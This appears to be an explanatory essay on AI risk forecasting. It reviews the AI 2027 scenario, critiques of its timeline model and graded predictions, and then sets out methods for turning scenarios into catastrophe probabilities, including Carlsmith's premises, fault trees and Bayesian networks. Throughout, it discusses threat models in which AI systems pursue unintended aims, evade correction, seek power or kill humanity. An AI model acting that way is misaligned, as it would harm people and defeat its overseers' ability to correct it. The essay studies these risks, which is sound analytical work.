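One of the project's examples is a law that makes AI developers liable for harm their systems cause. If Congress passes it in 2026, companies hold back some risky public releases, which is a gain. But by 2027 in the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain is using an unreleased system called Agent-4 to speed up its research fifty-fold, without knowing whether it is safe, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. If OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, it gives up its lead. If it keeps using Agent-4, nobody sues unless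 something goes wrong, and a large enough disaster may leave no court to hear the case. OpenBrain's best move looks much the same as it would without the law, so the ending doesn't change.

Someone who favours liability has two good answers. They may be more worried about criminals misusing AI, in which case the courts survive and the law works. Or they may see liability as one part of a larger package. Both answers are acceptable under the project's approach, but the writer should say how much they had to change the main scenario before the law made a difference, and how likely the changed version is.

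The method also changed the project's plans. While drafting a story in which the United States and China agree to pause, the team realised that each country would look for ways to cheat, and that much of the technology for detecting cheating did not exist. They added a crash programme to develop it.

Governments do not always follow their interests, so a story in equilibrium can still be unrealistic. The project allows for ignorance and failed coordination if the writer explains why they happen. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement. The project compares the test to requiring blueprints from a construction firm, which rules out some bad bids but does not show that any bid is good.

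The project admits several costs:

- A story does not show which parts its author is sure of. It would be awkward to write that "with 38% probability" the government nationalises the industry.
- Readers can't tell which details the conclusion depends on, so they may argue about trivial ones.
- Writing something concrete can make the author more confident while confusions remain in the parts they skipped over.
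- Authors can fix on one path, partly because a future described in detail becomes easier to imagine and so seems more likely, an effect that the section on how far the estimates can be trusted explains.

Footnotes and outside reviewers help with the first three. For the last, the project recommends writing more scenarios with different starting conditions and branch points, which means returning to a scenario set.

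Another way to produce such stories is a tabletop exercise, in which each player takes the part of an actor, such as a government or a company, and pursues that actor's goals. The AI Futures Project values these exercises because the resulting scenarios are roughly in equilibrium. If the story needs one side to overlook an obvious advantage, the person playing that side will probably notice, whereas a single author has to check every side alone. But the players are not the real officials, and each session yields only one path, so 25 sessions give little evidence about how often each outcome would occur.

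### A scenario that recommends a course

The story with the crash programme became *AI 2040*, which AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the agreement includes verification, and even with the delay only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s.

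Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario assumes the government does what its authors recommend. The UK scenarios, by contrast, leave out any government response. Lifland agreed with AXRP's interviewer that the two AI Futures Project scenarios also differ in where they are hopeful. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the government's actions are a forecast and the success of the technical work is a hope. AI 2040 tries to forecast the technical work, and its hopeful part is that governments make good decisions.

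A reviewer can test AI 2040's conditional claim that the course it describes, if taken, would lead to the result it describes. The scenario will not have failed as a prediction if no agreement is signed. One reader of the announcement objected that controls on data centres would fail if researchers published a method for building dangerous AI on modest hardware. Kokotajlo replied that forbidding researchers to share ideas would have some benefits, but would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The scenario does include slowing research into better algorithms, so the dispute is over how far restrictions on research should go.

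Kokotajlo also sees a weakness in the plot of AI 2040, where almost nothing important happens before the deal with China. He now thinks that serious American regulation would probably come first and make the deal easier to reach. An assessor using the scenario should try that order of events too.

### The earlier scenario

A scenario offered as a prediction can be checked against events. Kokotajlo had already published one, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo and colleagues credit it with predicting chain-of-thought (AI models writing out intermediate reasoning), the use of more computing power on each answer, broad controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million.

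*Introducing AI 2027*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists some wrong predictions in the 2021 story. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, rather than in mid-2024 as the story predicted. AI beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022, three years earlier than predicted. The predicted rise in AI-written propaganda did not happen.

This is an impressive record, though the praise came from his own colleagues and no one seems to have set the scoring criteria in advance. He was also predicting how existing trends would continue. His success gives less reason to trust his predictions about what happens after AI takes over AI research, because no one's predictions about that period have been tested yet.

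### The timeline model and its critics

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called the narrative of AI 2027 "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* (2026). Fazl Barez, who researches AI safety at Oxford, disagreed with the timeline but thought the project had started important discussions.

The most thorough criticism is of the timeline supplement. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, worked through its code. The supplement relies on time horizons, a measure from METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do. A model's time horizon is how long human experts take to do the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, here 80%. The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes and estimated when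 it would be long enough for a "superhuman coder". Lifland set the required horizon at ten years, and his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic set it at a month and a half.

They gave a weight of 40–45% to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, even an endless series of doublings takes only

$$4.5 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \cdots) = \frac{4.5}{1 - 0.9} = 45 \text{ months}.$$

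The horizon therefore becomes infinite within four years, whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user started the simulation with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, with a median of 2035.

Lifland defends the curve by arguing that an AI better than every human at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so growth has to outpace an exponential at some point. He also thinks that moving from hundred-year tasks to five-hundred-year tasks would take fewer new skills than moving from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks. These are reasonable arguments that the curve will eventually bend upwards, but they don't show that it was already bending in 2025, or by 10% per doubling. Lifland told AXRP that the difficulty of setting the curve's shape may be the method's biggest limitation.

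titotal found other faults. A second version of the model was supposed to begin with a curve fitted to scores on a research benchmark, but the code ignored the fit and used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. A graph that the team shared as AI 2027's prediction did not come from the model at all. To show how little the data settled, titotal drew six curves through METR's eleven data points, each with some argument for why certain points might not count. They put superhuman coders anywhere from less than a year away to never.

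Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty and agreed to fix several mistakes. They maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and that nobody had published a better forecast. Others took positions in between. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data, while *The practical value of flawed models* praises the critique but defends using imperfect models. titotal advised looking for plans that would still work even if the forecast is badly wrong.

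The critique weakens the supplement more than the story, because Kokotajlo used his own judgement to choose the year in the story before the model existed. But anyone who trusted the story because a simulation seemed to support it had less reason to trust it than they thought.

### Marking AI 2027

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the first chapters with events. They expressed each result as a pace. A pace of 1 means that the real world is moving as fast as the story, and 0.5 means half as fast. In effect,

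$$\text{pace} = \frac{\text{time the change takes in the story}}{\text{time it takes in reality}}.$$

As a rough example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. The story has valuations of $500 billion by June, and OpenAI reached that figure in October. The increase took about six months instead of about two, so it happened at around a third of the story's pace.

Their overall figure was roughly 65%. The parts varied a good deal:

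| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Lead of the top US company over its US competitors | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Growth in computing power | Rapid | Mostly on pace, though probably no training run much larger than GPT-4.5's |

The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo got a mean of 75% and a median of 84% across all 15, but between 58% and 66% when they averaged within categories first, so that computing power counted only once.

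Suppose, for example, that the seven computing predictions were exactly on pace and the other eight averaged 0.53. The mean of all 15 would be $(7 \times 1 + 8 \times 0.53)/15 \approx 0.75$. If computing were instead one of five equally weighted categories, and the other four were each at 0.53, the mean would be $(1 + 4 \times 0.53)/5 \approx 0.62$. The notes to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* give a reason for preferring categories: the forecasters are mainly unsure what capabilities a given amount of computing power will produce, and they can track capabilities directly. That seems right, and they deserve credit for choosing the less flattering number and printing both.

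Some results depended on what the markers compared. METR's time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that matches the story, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken graph that the team had published. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an earlier check by an outsider, credited the model Claude Opus 4.1 with 80% on SWE-bench Verified, against the team's 74.5%, and called the story's benchmark prediction remarkably close. Anyone writing a scenario to be marked later should specify which score will count.

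The weakest measure was uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI development. Second Thoughts, an AI newsletter, drew attention to its score of 17%. The AI Futures Project replied that most of the shortfall came from a change in its starting estimate. It said that when it published AI 2027, it had not yet seen a METR study suggesting that AI tools slowed programmers down, so it had set early-2025 uplift too high. Uplift did grow during 2025, but only to about the level the project had originally estimated for early 2025.

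Lifland and Kokotajlo then used the pace to adjust their forecast. In the story, takeoff runs through 2027, from about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those months by the pace, 0.65, gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Because they expected investment in computing power and staff to grow more slowly, they moved the range later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

In July 2026 they raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 75%, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70–90%. The August figure is not directly comparable with February's, because the authors had dropped the old benchmark and computing predictions and split uplift into two measures. They also found errors in the mid-2026 chapter that the pace figure doesn't measure. China had apparently not merged its AI projects, and American companies had not reached the predicted level of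 security.

Such misses expose a weakness in the method, because a pace is meaningful only if events are following the story's path, faster or slower. If every delay counts as a lower pace, no delay can show that the story is wrong. The authors do ask whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely" before they calculate anything, but they don't say how many misses like the one about China would show that they are. A scenario writer can avoid this problem by listing, before publication, a few events that would mean the world has diverged from the story.

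### The most likely year and the median year

On 22 November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the front page of AI 2027. They wrote that 2027 was their modal (most likely) year for AGI when they published, and that their medians (the dates by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving) were somewhat later.

A forecaster's most likely year for AGI can differ from their median year because AGI could arrive a little sooner than expected or much later. For example, a forecaster might give a 10% chance to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and the remaining 45% to later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the running total doesn't pass 50% until 2029. This forecaster could publish a story set in 2027 as a best guess and still think there is a 70% chance that AGI won't arrive by the end of that year.

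Long tails also complicate forecasts with several stages. Lifland's median dates for automated programming and AGI were about three years apart, but his median for the gap between them was about 1.25 years. For similar reasons, a scenario in which every stage takes its most likely time will tend to end earlier than the most likely end date for the whole sequence.

The note did not prevent the confusion. In January 2026, newspapers reported that the team had postponed its forecast by years. The Independent, for example, described a delay of about three years. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) complains that this and other articles compared the old most likely year with a new model's output. That output used Lifland's settings, which several of the articles attributed to Kokotajlo. A fair comparison sets one person's median against the same person's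 earlier median:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (AI 2027 published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo moved his dates back by more than two years, and Lifland moved his back by more than three. Lifland told AXRP that their most likely years had shifted much less, to around 2028 or 2029.

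The forecast dates then moved earlier again. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. This milestone is reached when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

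This supports the story but counts against the model. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the team's model had implied a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The team had not worked out why the model was so far off, and warned that they had published in a hurry. One of their new estimates, a median of February 2027, uses only the simulation runs that match METR's figure, so it relies on rare runs of a model that has just made a large error. Their simpler extrapolations mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and these deserve more weight until someone has explained the error.

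### What early accuracy shows about the later chapters

The chapters that can be checked so far mostly describe rising revenue, better benchmark scores and larger data centres, which many people who doubted the later chapters also expected. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, points out that someone can expect AGI late without expecting benchmark scores to rise slowly, because they may think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it. Epoch AI identifies this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the AI company Mechanize.

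Evidence separates two views only if one of them made it more likely than the other did. Suppose a reader gives the takeoff in AI 2027 a 20% chance. They think that a 2025 as close to the story as the real one had a 60% chance of occurring if takeoff was coming and a 50% chance if it wasn't. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.5} \approx 23\%.$$

A good first chapter has changed this reader's probability of takeoff by three points. An observation five times as likely if takeoff was coming as if it wasn't would have raised that probability from 20% to 56%.

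METR's estimate is closer to the second kind, because it concerns AI speeding up its own development, which drives the middle of the story. People who expected AI to stay a useful tool for programmers had less reason to predict this speedup. The estimate is still rough and covers only one company, and it doesn't show how long the speedup can last before research gets harder or computing power runs short.

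The final chapters depend on the AI's goals, how a committee votes, and whether two governments make a deal. Revenue and programming scores are almost no help in predicting any of these. Lifland, who helped write the scenario, now expects the middle of the story to come true on time but doubts part of its ending. He puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%, because keeping them alive would take few of its resources.

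## How to get a probability from a scenario

AI 2027 makes hundreds of specific claims, and the chance that all of them come true is practically zero. A risk assessor needs the probability of a much broader outcome, such as people losing control of an AI system that then causes a catastrophe within ten years. The usual approach is to identify the few steps that harm depends on, estimate the probability of each, and combine the estimates.

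### The chain rule

If four events must all happen, the probability of the whole sequence is

$$P(A,B,C,D) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A,B) \times P(D \mid A,B,C).$$

The vertical bar means "given", so $P(B \mid A)$ is the conditional probability of $B$, assuming that $A$ has happened. The rule holds whether or not the events influence one another, as long as each factor assumes that all the earlier events have happened.

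The example below is invented. Its numbers make the arithmetic easy and are not evidence about AI.

- **Automation:** within ten years, AI does most AI research (0.6).
- **Unintended aims:** given that, a system pursues aims nobody intended while people are using it for something high-stakes, such as running a payments network (0.3).
- **Failed correction:** given both, nobody corrects the system in time (0.2).
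- **Catastrophe:** given all three, the harm becomes catastrophic (0.25).

The product is $0.6 \times 0.3 \times 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.009$, or 0.9%.

Readers easily lose track of the conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting surveys and tournaments, regularly questions a group called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a 50% chance that, if this happens, it happens by 2050. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly $0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%$, but anyone who remembers only "median 2050" will take it to be 50%.

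### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree applies the chain rule forwards. The analyst starts from one event, draws a branch for each thing that could happen next, and assigns a probability to every branch. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of its ending. The invented example has five endings.

| Ending | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI does not do most AI research | 0.4 | 40% |
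| It does, but no system pursues unintended aims in high-stakes use | 0.6 × 0.7 | 42% |
| A system does, and people correct it in time | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 14.4% |
| They fail to, but the harm falls short of catastrophe | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.75 | 2.7% |
| Catastrophe | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.25 | 0.9% |

The endings exclude one another, so their probabilities must add up to 100%, which is a quick check on the arithmetic. The tree also makes the 0.9% easier to challenge. Anyone who accepts that figure also accepts an 18% chance that a system in high-stakes use will pursue unintended aims, and a critic who finds 18% absurd can dispute that branch.

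To build a fault tree, the analyst writes the catastrophe at the top and works back to its possible causes. When several causes must all be present, the analyst joins them with an AND gate and multiplies their conditional probabilities. When any one cause is enough, the analyst uses an OR gate and adds the probabilities if the causes are mutually exclusive.

Correction might fail, for example, because the operators never notice the problem (0.12), or because they notice it and still fail to stop the system (0.08). These add up to the 0.2 in the event tree. Splitting the step this way helps someone choosing safeguards, because better monitoring would reduce the 0.12 but might not help when operators see the problem but depend on the system too much to switch it off.

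### When two steps share a cause

The most common mistake is to use an unconditional probability where the chain needs a conditional one. The assessor would make this mistake if they estimated the 0.2 for failed correction by averaging over every way the next ten years might go, instead of only over those in which a system has already gone wrong.

Let half the possible worlds be careful ones, where developers test thoroughly and keep people in charge, and half be rushed.

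| | Careful worlds | Rushed worlds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended aims | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Failed correction | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.005 | 0.175 | 0.09 |

The averages for the separate steps are the same as before, and multiplying them gives 0.06. But the chance of both is 0.09, because the worlds with the most misbehaviour are also the worst at correcting it. Among the worlds where a system pursues unintended aims, five in six are rushed (0.25 out of 0.30). The probability to use for failed correction is therefore

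$$\tfrac{5}{6} \times 0.35 + \tfrac{1}{6} \times 0.05 = 0.30,$$

and the total becomes $0.6 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.25 = 1.35\%$. It is half as large again as the first answer, although the average for every step is unchanged.

Dependence can also lower the total. Developers who see many failures might become good at catching them, so correction would be best in the worlds with the most misbehaviour. Swapping the 0.05 and the 0.35 in the table reduces the chance of both to 0.03 and the total to 0.45%. The same averages can therefore give totals that differ by a factor of three. General Electric overlooked dependence in its reactor-shutdown estimate, and Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk still tend to do so.

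### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain of this kind for AI is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). The paper estimates how likely it is that, by 2070, humanity will permanently lose power to AI systems pursuing their own objectives. Each probability in the chain assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
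| People can build, at an affordable cost, AI that beats the best humans at tasks that confer power, makes plans, and understands how power works | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of those in use do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
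| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the result to about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note raising it to more than 10%, but the note doesn't include new probabilities for the individual premises. Raising the first five by no more than 11 percentage points each, to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, is enough to bring the result to 10%.

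The estimate is now dated, because AI progress since 2021 has made the probabilities in the top two rows look far too low. Setting both to 100% and leaving the rest unchanged raises the estimate to 9.9%. Most current disagreement is about the remaining rows.

Carlsmith called his figures unstable and subjective, and said he had not worded the premises precisely enough for a prediction market. He gave numbers because phrases like "significant risk" make it hard to see where people disagree. He also warned that the people he talked to most about the subject were selected for being worried about it.

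### The dispute over long chains

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, thinks estimates like this are too low. He named the error the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example is Nate Silver's 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages, gave Trump about a 50% chance of surviving each, and arrived at roughly 2%.

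*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* quotes Yudkowsky as suggesting that Silver imagined the later stages using his existing picture of the race. A candidate who had survived the early stages would have shown that this picture was wrong, so his chances at the next stage should have been well above 50%. Yudkowsky adds that knowing the rule is not enough, because people who imagine an event seldom change their minds as much as they would if it happened.

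Another complaint is that people avoid probabilities near 100%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination in late March 2016. That implied roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention, and a cautious forecaster might have called the 90% overconfident. The effect gets worse with more steps. If someone splits a claim that deserves 80% into ten equally likely steps, each step needs about 97.8%. Someone who never goes above 90% will give the claim at most $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$.

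The last complaint is that the harm may not require every step in the scenario. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, has argued that AI could ruin humanity by many routes, while survival requires many things to go right. On that view, an analyst who multiplies the probabilities of the steps along a single route to disaster is using the wrong chain of events.

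Carlsmith had anticipated most of this. He agreed that his figure was a lower bound even for the kind of catastrophe he was studying, since researchers might, for example, build such systems out of curiosity without any strong incentive. He also restated the argument with fewer premises, and in terms of things going well, to see whether his answers stayed consistent. But he replied that some outcomes do need many conditions, which a short argument can hide, and that finding a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better.

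This reply seems right about the mathematics. The chain rule is valid, so the dispute is over how people apply it. Soares's reversal has the opposite problem. Suppose survival needs five things, each with a conditional probability of 80%. Multiplying gives a 33% chance of survival and therefore a 67% chance of ruin, so the same reluctance to write 98% now raises the estimated risk.

An assessor can estimate the risk in several ways, as Carlsmith did. Someone who gets 1.35% from the invented chain might put the chance of such a catastrophe at 5% when asked directly. Then the probabilities assigned to the steps are too low, the direct estimate is too high, or the person is thinking of a route the chain leaves out. It helps to find out which before averaging the two numbers.

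### Several routes to one harm

Routes to the same harm can overlap, as the UK government's scenarios do, and the assessor again has to subtract the overlap. Suppose an assessor adds AI-enabled cyberattack to the invented example and gives it a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If 0.4 percentage points of that come from attacks launched by the system whose unintended aims nobody corrected, the two entries overlap by that amount. The combined risk is then $1.35 + 1 - 0.4 = 1.95\%$, not 2.35%.

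A cleaner way is to define routes that can't overlap. The assessor could put every catastrophe that a human intended under misuse and every other one under loss of control, then add the two probabilities. The assessor would still need a rule for mixed cases, such as a criminal who releases a system and then loses control of it.

Adding the probabilities of two independent routes causes little error when both are unlikely. If each has a 1% chance, the chance that both occur, which the sum counts twice, is only one in ten thousand. The error is much larger when the probabilities are larger. Independent routes of 40% and 30% have a combined probability of 58%, but adding them gives 70%.

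*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that a long list of routes can produce the reverse of Yudkowsky's fallacy. If twenty independent routes are each given a 5% probability, the chance of at least one is 64%. If each deserves only 1%, the chance is 18%. Overestimates too small for anyone to dispute individually can therefore make an unlikely outcome look likely.

The same problem affects a large study by MIT researchers, published in June 2026, which asked 272 experts about 24 categories of AI risk. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts judged 18 of the categories more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. Those 18 include dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, and one disaster could easily count under all of these, so it would be a mistake to treat the 18 as independent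 and calculate at least an 85% chance of catastrophe. The ratings can help rank concerns, but they don't give an overall probability.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

An assessor who gives unintended aims a probability of 0.3 probably doesn't think 0.3 is more accurate than 0.2 or 0.4. Giving a range is more candid, and it changes the result in a way that surprises most people.

Keep automation at 0.6, and let each of the other three steps take a low, middle or high value with equal probability.

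| Step | Low | Middle | High | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended aims | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Failed correction | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Catastrophe | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

If the three choices are independent, there are 27 equally likely combinations. The mean risk across them is still 0.9%. The median is only 0.14%, because most combinations contain at least one small number, which makes the product small. The combination with all three high values has a risk of 11% and accounts for nearly half of the mean.

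For an assessor who believes these ranges, the probability of catastrophe is the mean. If many combinations were drawn at random and each played out, catastrophe would happen 0.9% of the time. The median describes a typical combination, so reporting it alone leaves out the cases where most of the danger lies. It is better to report both, with a sentence on why they differ.

The mean and median of different people's estimates also differ. In December 2024, AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers how likely it was that future AI progress would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey published by Portfolio, gives the mean answer as 18.3% and the median as 10%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, about a quarter of respondents gave at least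 25%, which pulls the mean up. The mean is the number to use if every respondent is equally likely to be right, but the median is safer if some of the high answers come from people who misread the question.

Real ranges are usually continuous, so analysts can't list every combination of values. Instead, they sample combinations using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value from each step's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. Analysts then calculate the mean, median and spread of the results.

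Sampling these values independently would repeat the earlier mistake about dependence. The program should first pick a careful or a rushed world, then draw values for unintended aims and failed correction from the ranges for that world. Where there is no obvious shared cause to pick first, analysts can use a copula, a function that sets how strongly uncertain quantities move together. Drawing more samples reduces sampling noise but doesn't correct errors from badly chosen ranges.

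### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram for keeping track of dependence when there are many factors. Each factor is a node, an arrow runs from each factor to those it directly influences, and each node has a table of probabilities for every combination of the nodes pointing to it (its "parents"). The probability of any complete outcome is the product

$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i).$$

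This greatly reduces the number of probabilities the analyst has to estimate. Twenty yes-or-no factors have over a million possible combinations, but if no factor has more than three parents, the analyst needs at most 160 probabilities. The number is smaller because the analyst leaves out arrows, and each missing arrow is a claim that one factor has no direct influence on another. A reviewer should therefore spend as much time on the missing arrows as on the probabilities.

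In the invented example, the kind of world (rushed or careful) is a node with arrows to both unintended aims and failed correction. The analyst can also reason from evidence back to causes. Before the analyst sees any evidence, the probability of a rushed world is 50%. It rises to 83% after a system is caught pursuing unintended aims, and falls only to 77% if people then correct the system in time. Because careful worlds seldom have such incidents, even a well-handled one is evidence of a rushed world in this model, though a developer might find it reassuring.

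The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project published a large map of this kind in 2022, turning an earlier diagram of disagreements about AI safety into a software model. The model covers the possible paths to very capable AI, how abruptly progress might come, whether training could produce systems with goals of their own, whether safety research would help, and how people might lose control. Users can enter probabilities for the nodes, but the report's main product is the structure rather than an overall figure. The map is therefore of limited use to someone who needs a number this month, but it can help people who disagree about the total find which earlier question they disagree on.

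### SaferAI's quantified models

SaferAI, where Touzet and most of the others on that paper work, has developed a more quantitative method. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts by defining scenarios and breaking each into quantities that analysts can estimate. They then estimate the risk without AI, choose indicators such as benchmark scores, judge how a given score would change each quantity, and combine the results into an estimate of total risk.

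*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model asks how many attackers there are, how often they attack, how likely an attack is to succeed and how much harm a successful one does. In outline,

$$\text{expected yearly harm} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attacks per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{harm per success}.$$

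Starting from a world without AI helps because there are at least some records of ordinary attacks. The experts then only have to judge the "uplift", the amount by which AI changes each factor. These changes multiply, so if AI made each of the four factors 1.5 times as large, expected harm would be about five times as large ($1.5^4 \approx 5.1$).

SaferAI's researchers collected estimates from human experts and from language models simulating experts, put them into a Bayesian network, and sampled from it. They found that AI raised the risk across the risk models by making attacks more effective, faster or able to reach more targets, and that the factor responsible varied by type of attack. Defenders can use the second finding even if they don't trust the total risk estimates, because blocking attacks and limiting their damage are separate tasks with separate budgets.

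The weakest step is inferring a change in the real world from a benchmark score. For example, the number of extra criminals who will use a model's added skill is mostly a matter of judgement. This judgement is explicit in the calculation, so a critic can at least replace it and run the calculation again.

### Asking experts

Almost every number in these models comes from somebody's judgement, so it matters how analysts ask for those judgements. The MIT study used the Delphi method. Over three rounds in late 2025, experts rated the risks anonymously, read each other's reasoning, and revised their answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the written reasons help analysts tell a real disagreement from a misread question.

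For a chain, the experts need to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Before asking how likely correction would be, an analyst can ask them to describe a world in which a system has already pursued unintended aims, including who was running it and why testing missed the problem. The analyst can also ask for the chance of both steps together and compare it with the product of the two separate estimates. In the invented example, an expert who says 0.3 and 0.2 but puts the chance of both at 0.09, not 0.06, has noticed that the steps are dependent without being told.

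The definition of the harm can change the probability more than the choice of experts can. The MIT study defined it as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked LEAP's experts about an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median answer was a 62% chance by 2050. For AI killing more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period, the median was 2% by 2050.

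Analysts have also begun to ask AI systems for forecasts. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* took the median forecast of four leading models and got a 6% chance of that more severe catastrophe by 2050, three times the human experts' figure. The models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The institute justifies using models partly by their accuracy on ordinary forecasting questions, on which one model had matched the best human forecasters in July.

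However, most questions in a chain are conditional. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement and are preparing a better test.

### Probabilities over a set of scenarios

If the scenarios in a set exclude one another and cover every possibility, an analyst can use their probabilities to find an overall risk:

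$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = \sum_i P(S_i) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid S_i).$$

The UK government's five scenarios meet neither condition. The Forecasting Research Institute's three descriptions of AI in 2030 come much closer. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs lasting five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. No future will match any of these exactly, so the institute asks which description fits best. This makes the three exhaustive, since even a complete standstill would count as slow.

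The wording of the question caused a dispute. In 2025 the institute reported that the average LEAP expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress, but it had asked what percentage of the panel's members would choose each description in 2030. A predicted share of the vote is not a probability, since a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain to win the election.

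As titotal shows in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, asking instead for the chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid" would still have mixed beliefs about progress with beliefs about the panel's judgement. Someone might give rapid progress a 23% chance, and think the panel would choose "rapid" 90% of the time if progress is rapid and 20% of the time if it is not. That person should give a $0.23 \times 0.9 + 0.77 \times 0.2 \approx 36\%$ chance that the panel chooses "rapid". The institute corrected its wording, and *Introducing LEAP* now gives the 23% and 28% as shares of panellists. It defended the indirect question by saying that somebody can score the answers in 2030. That is a fair reason, but the figures cannot be used as scenario probabilities.

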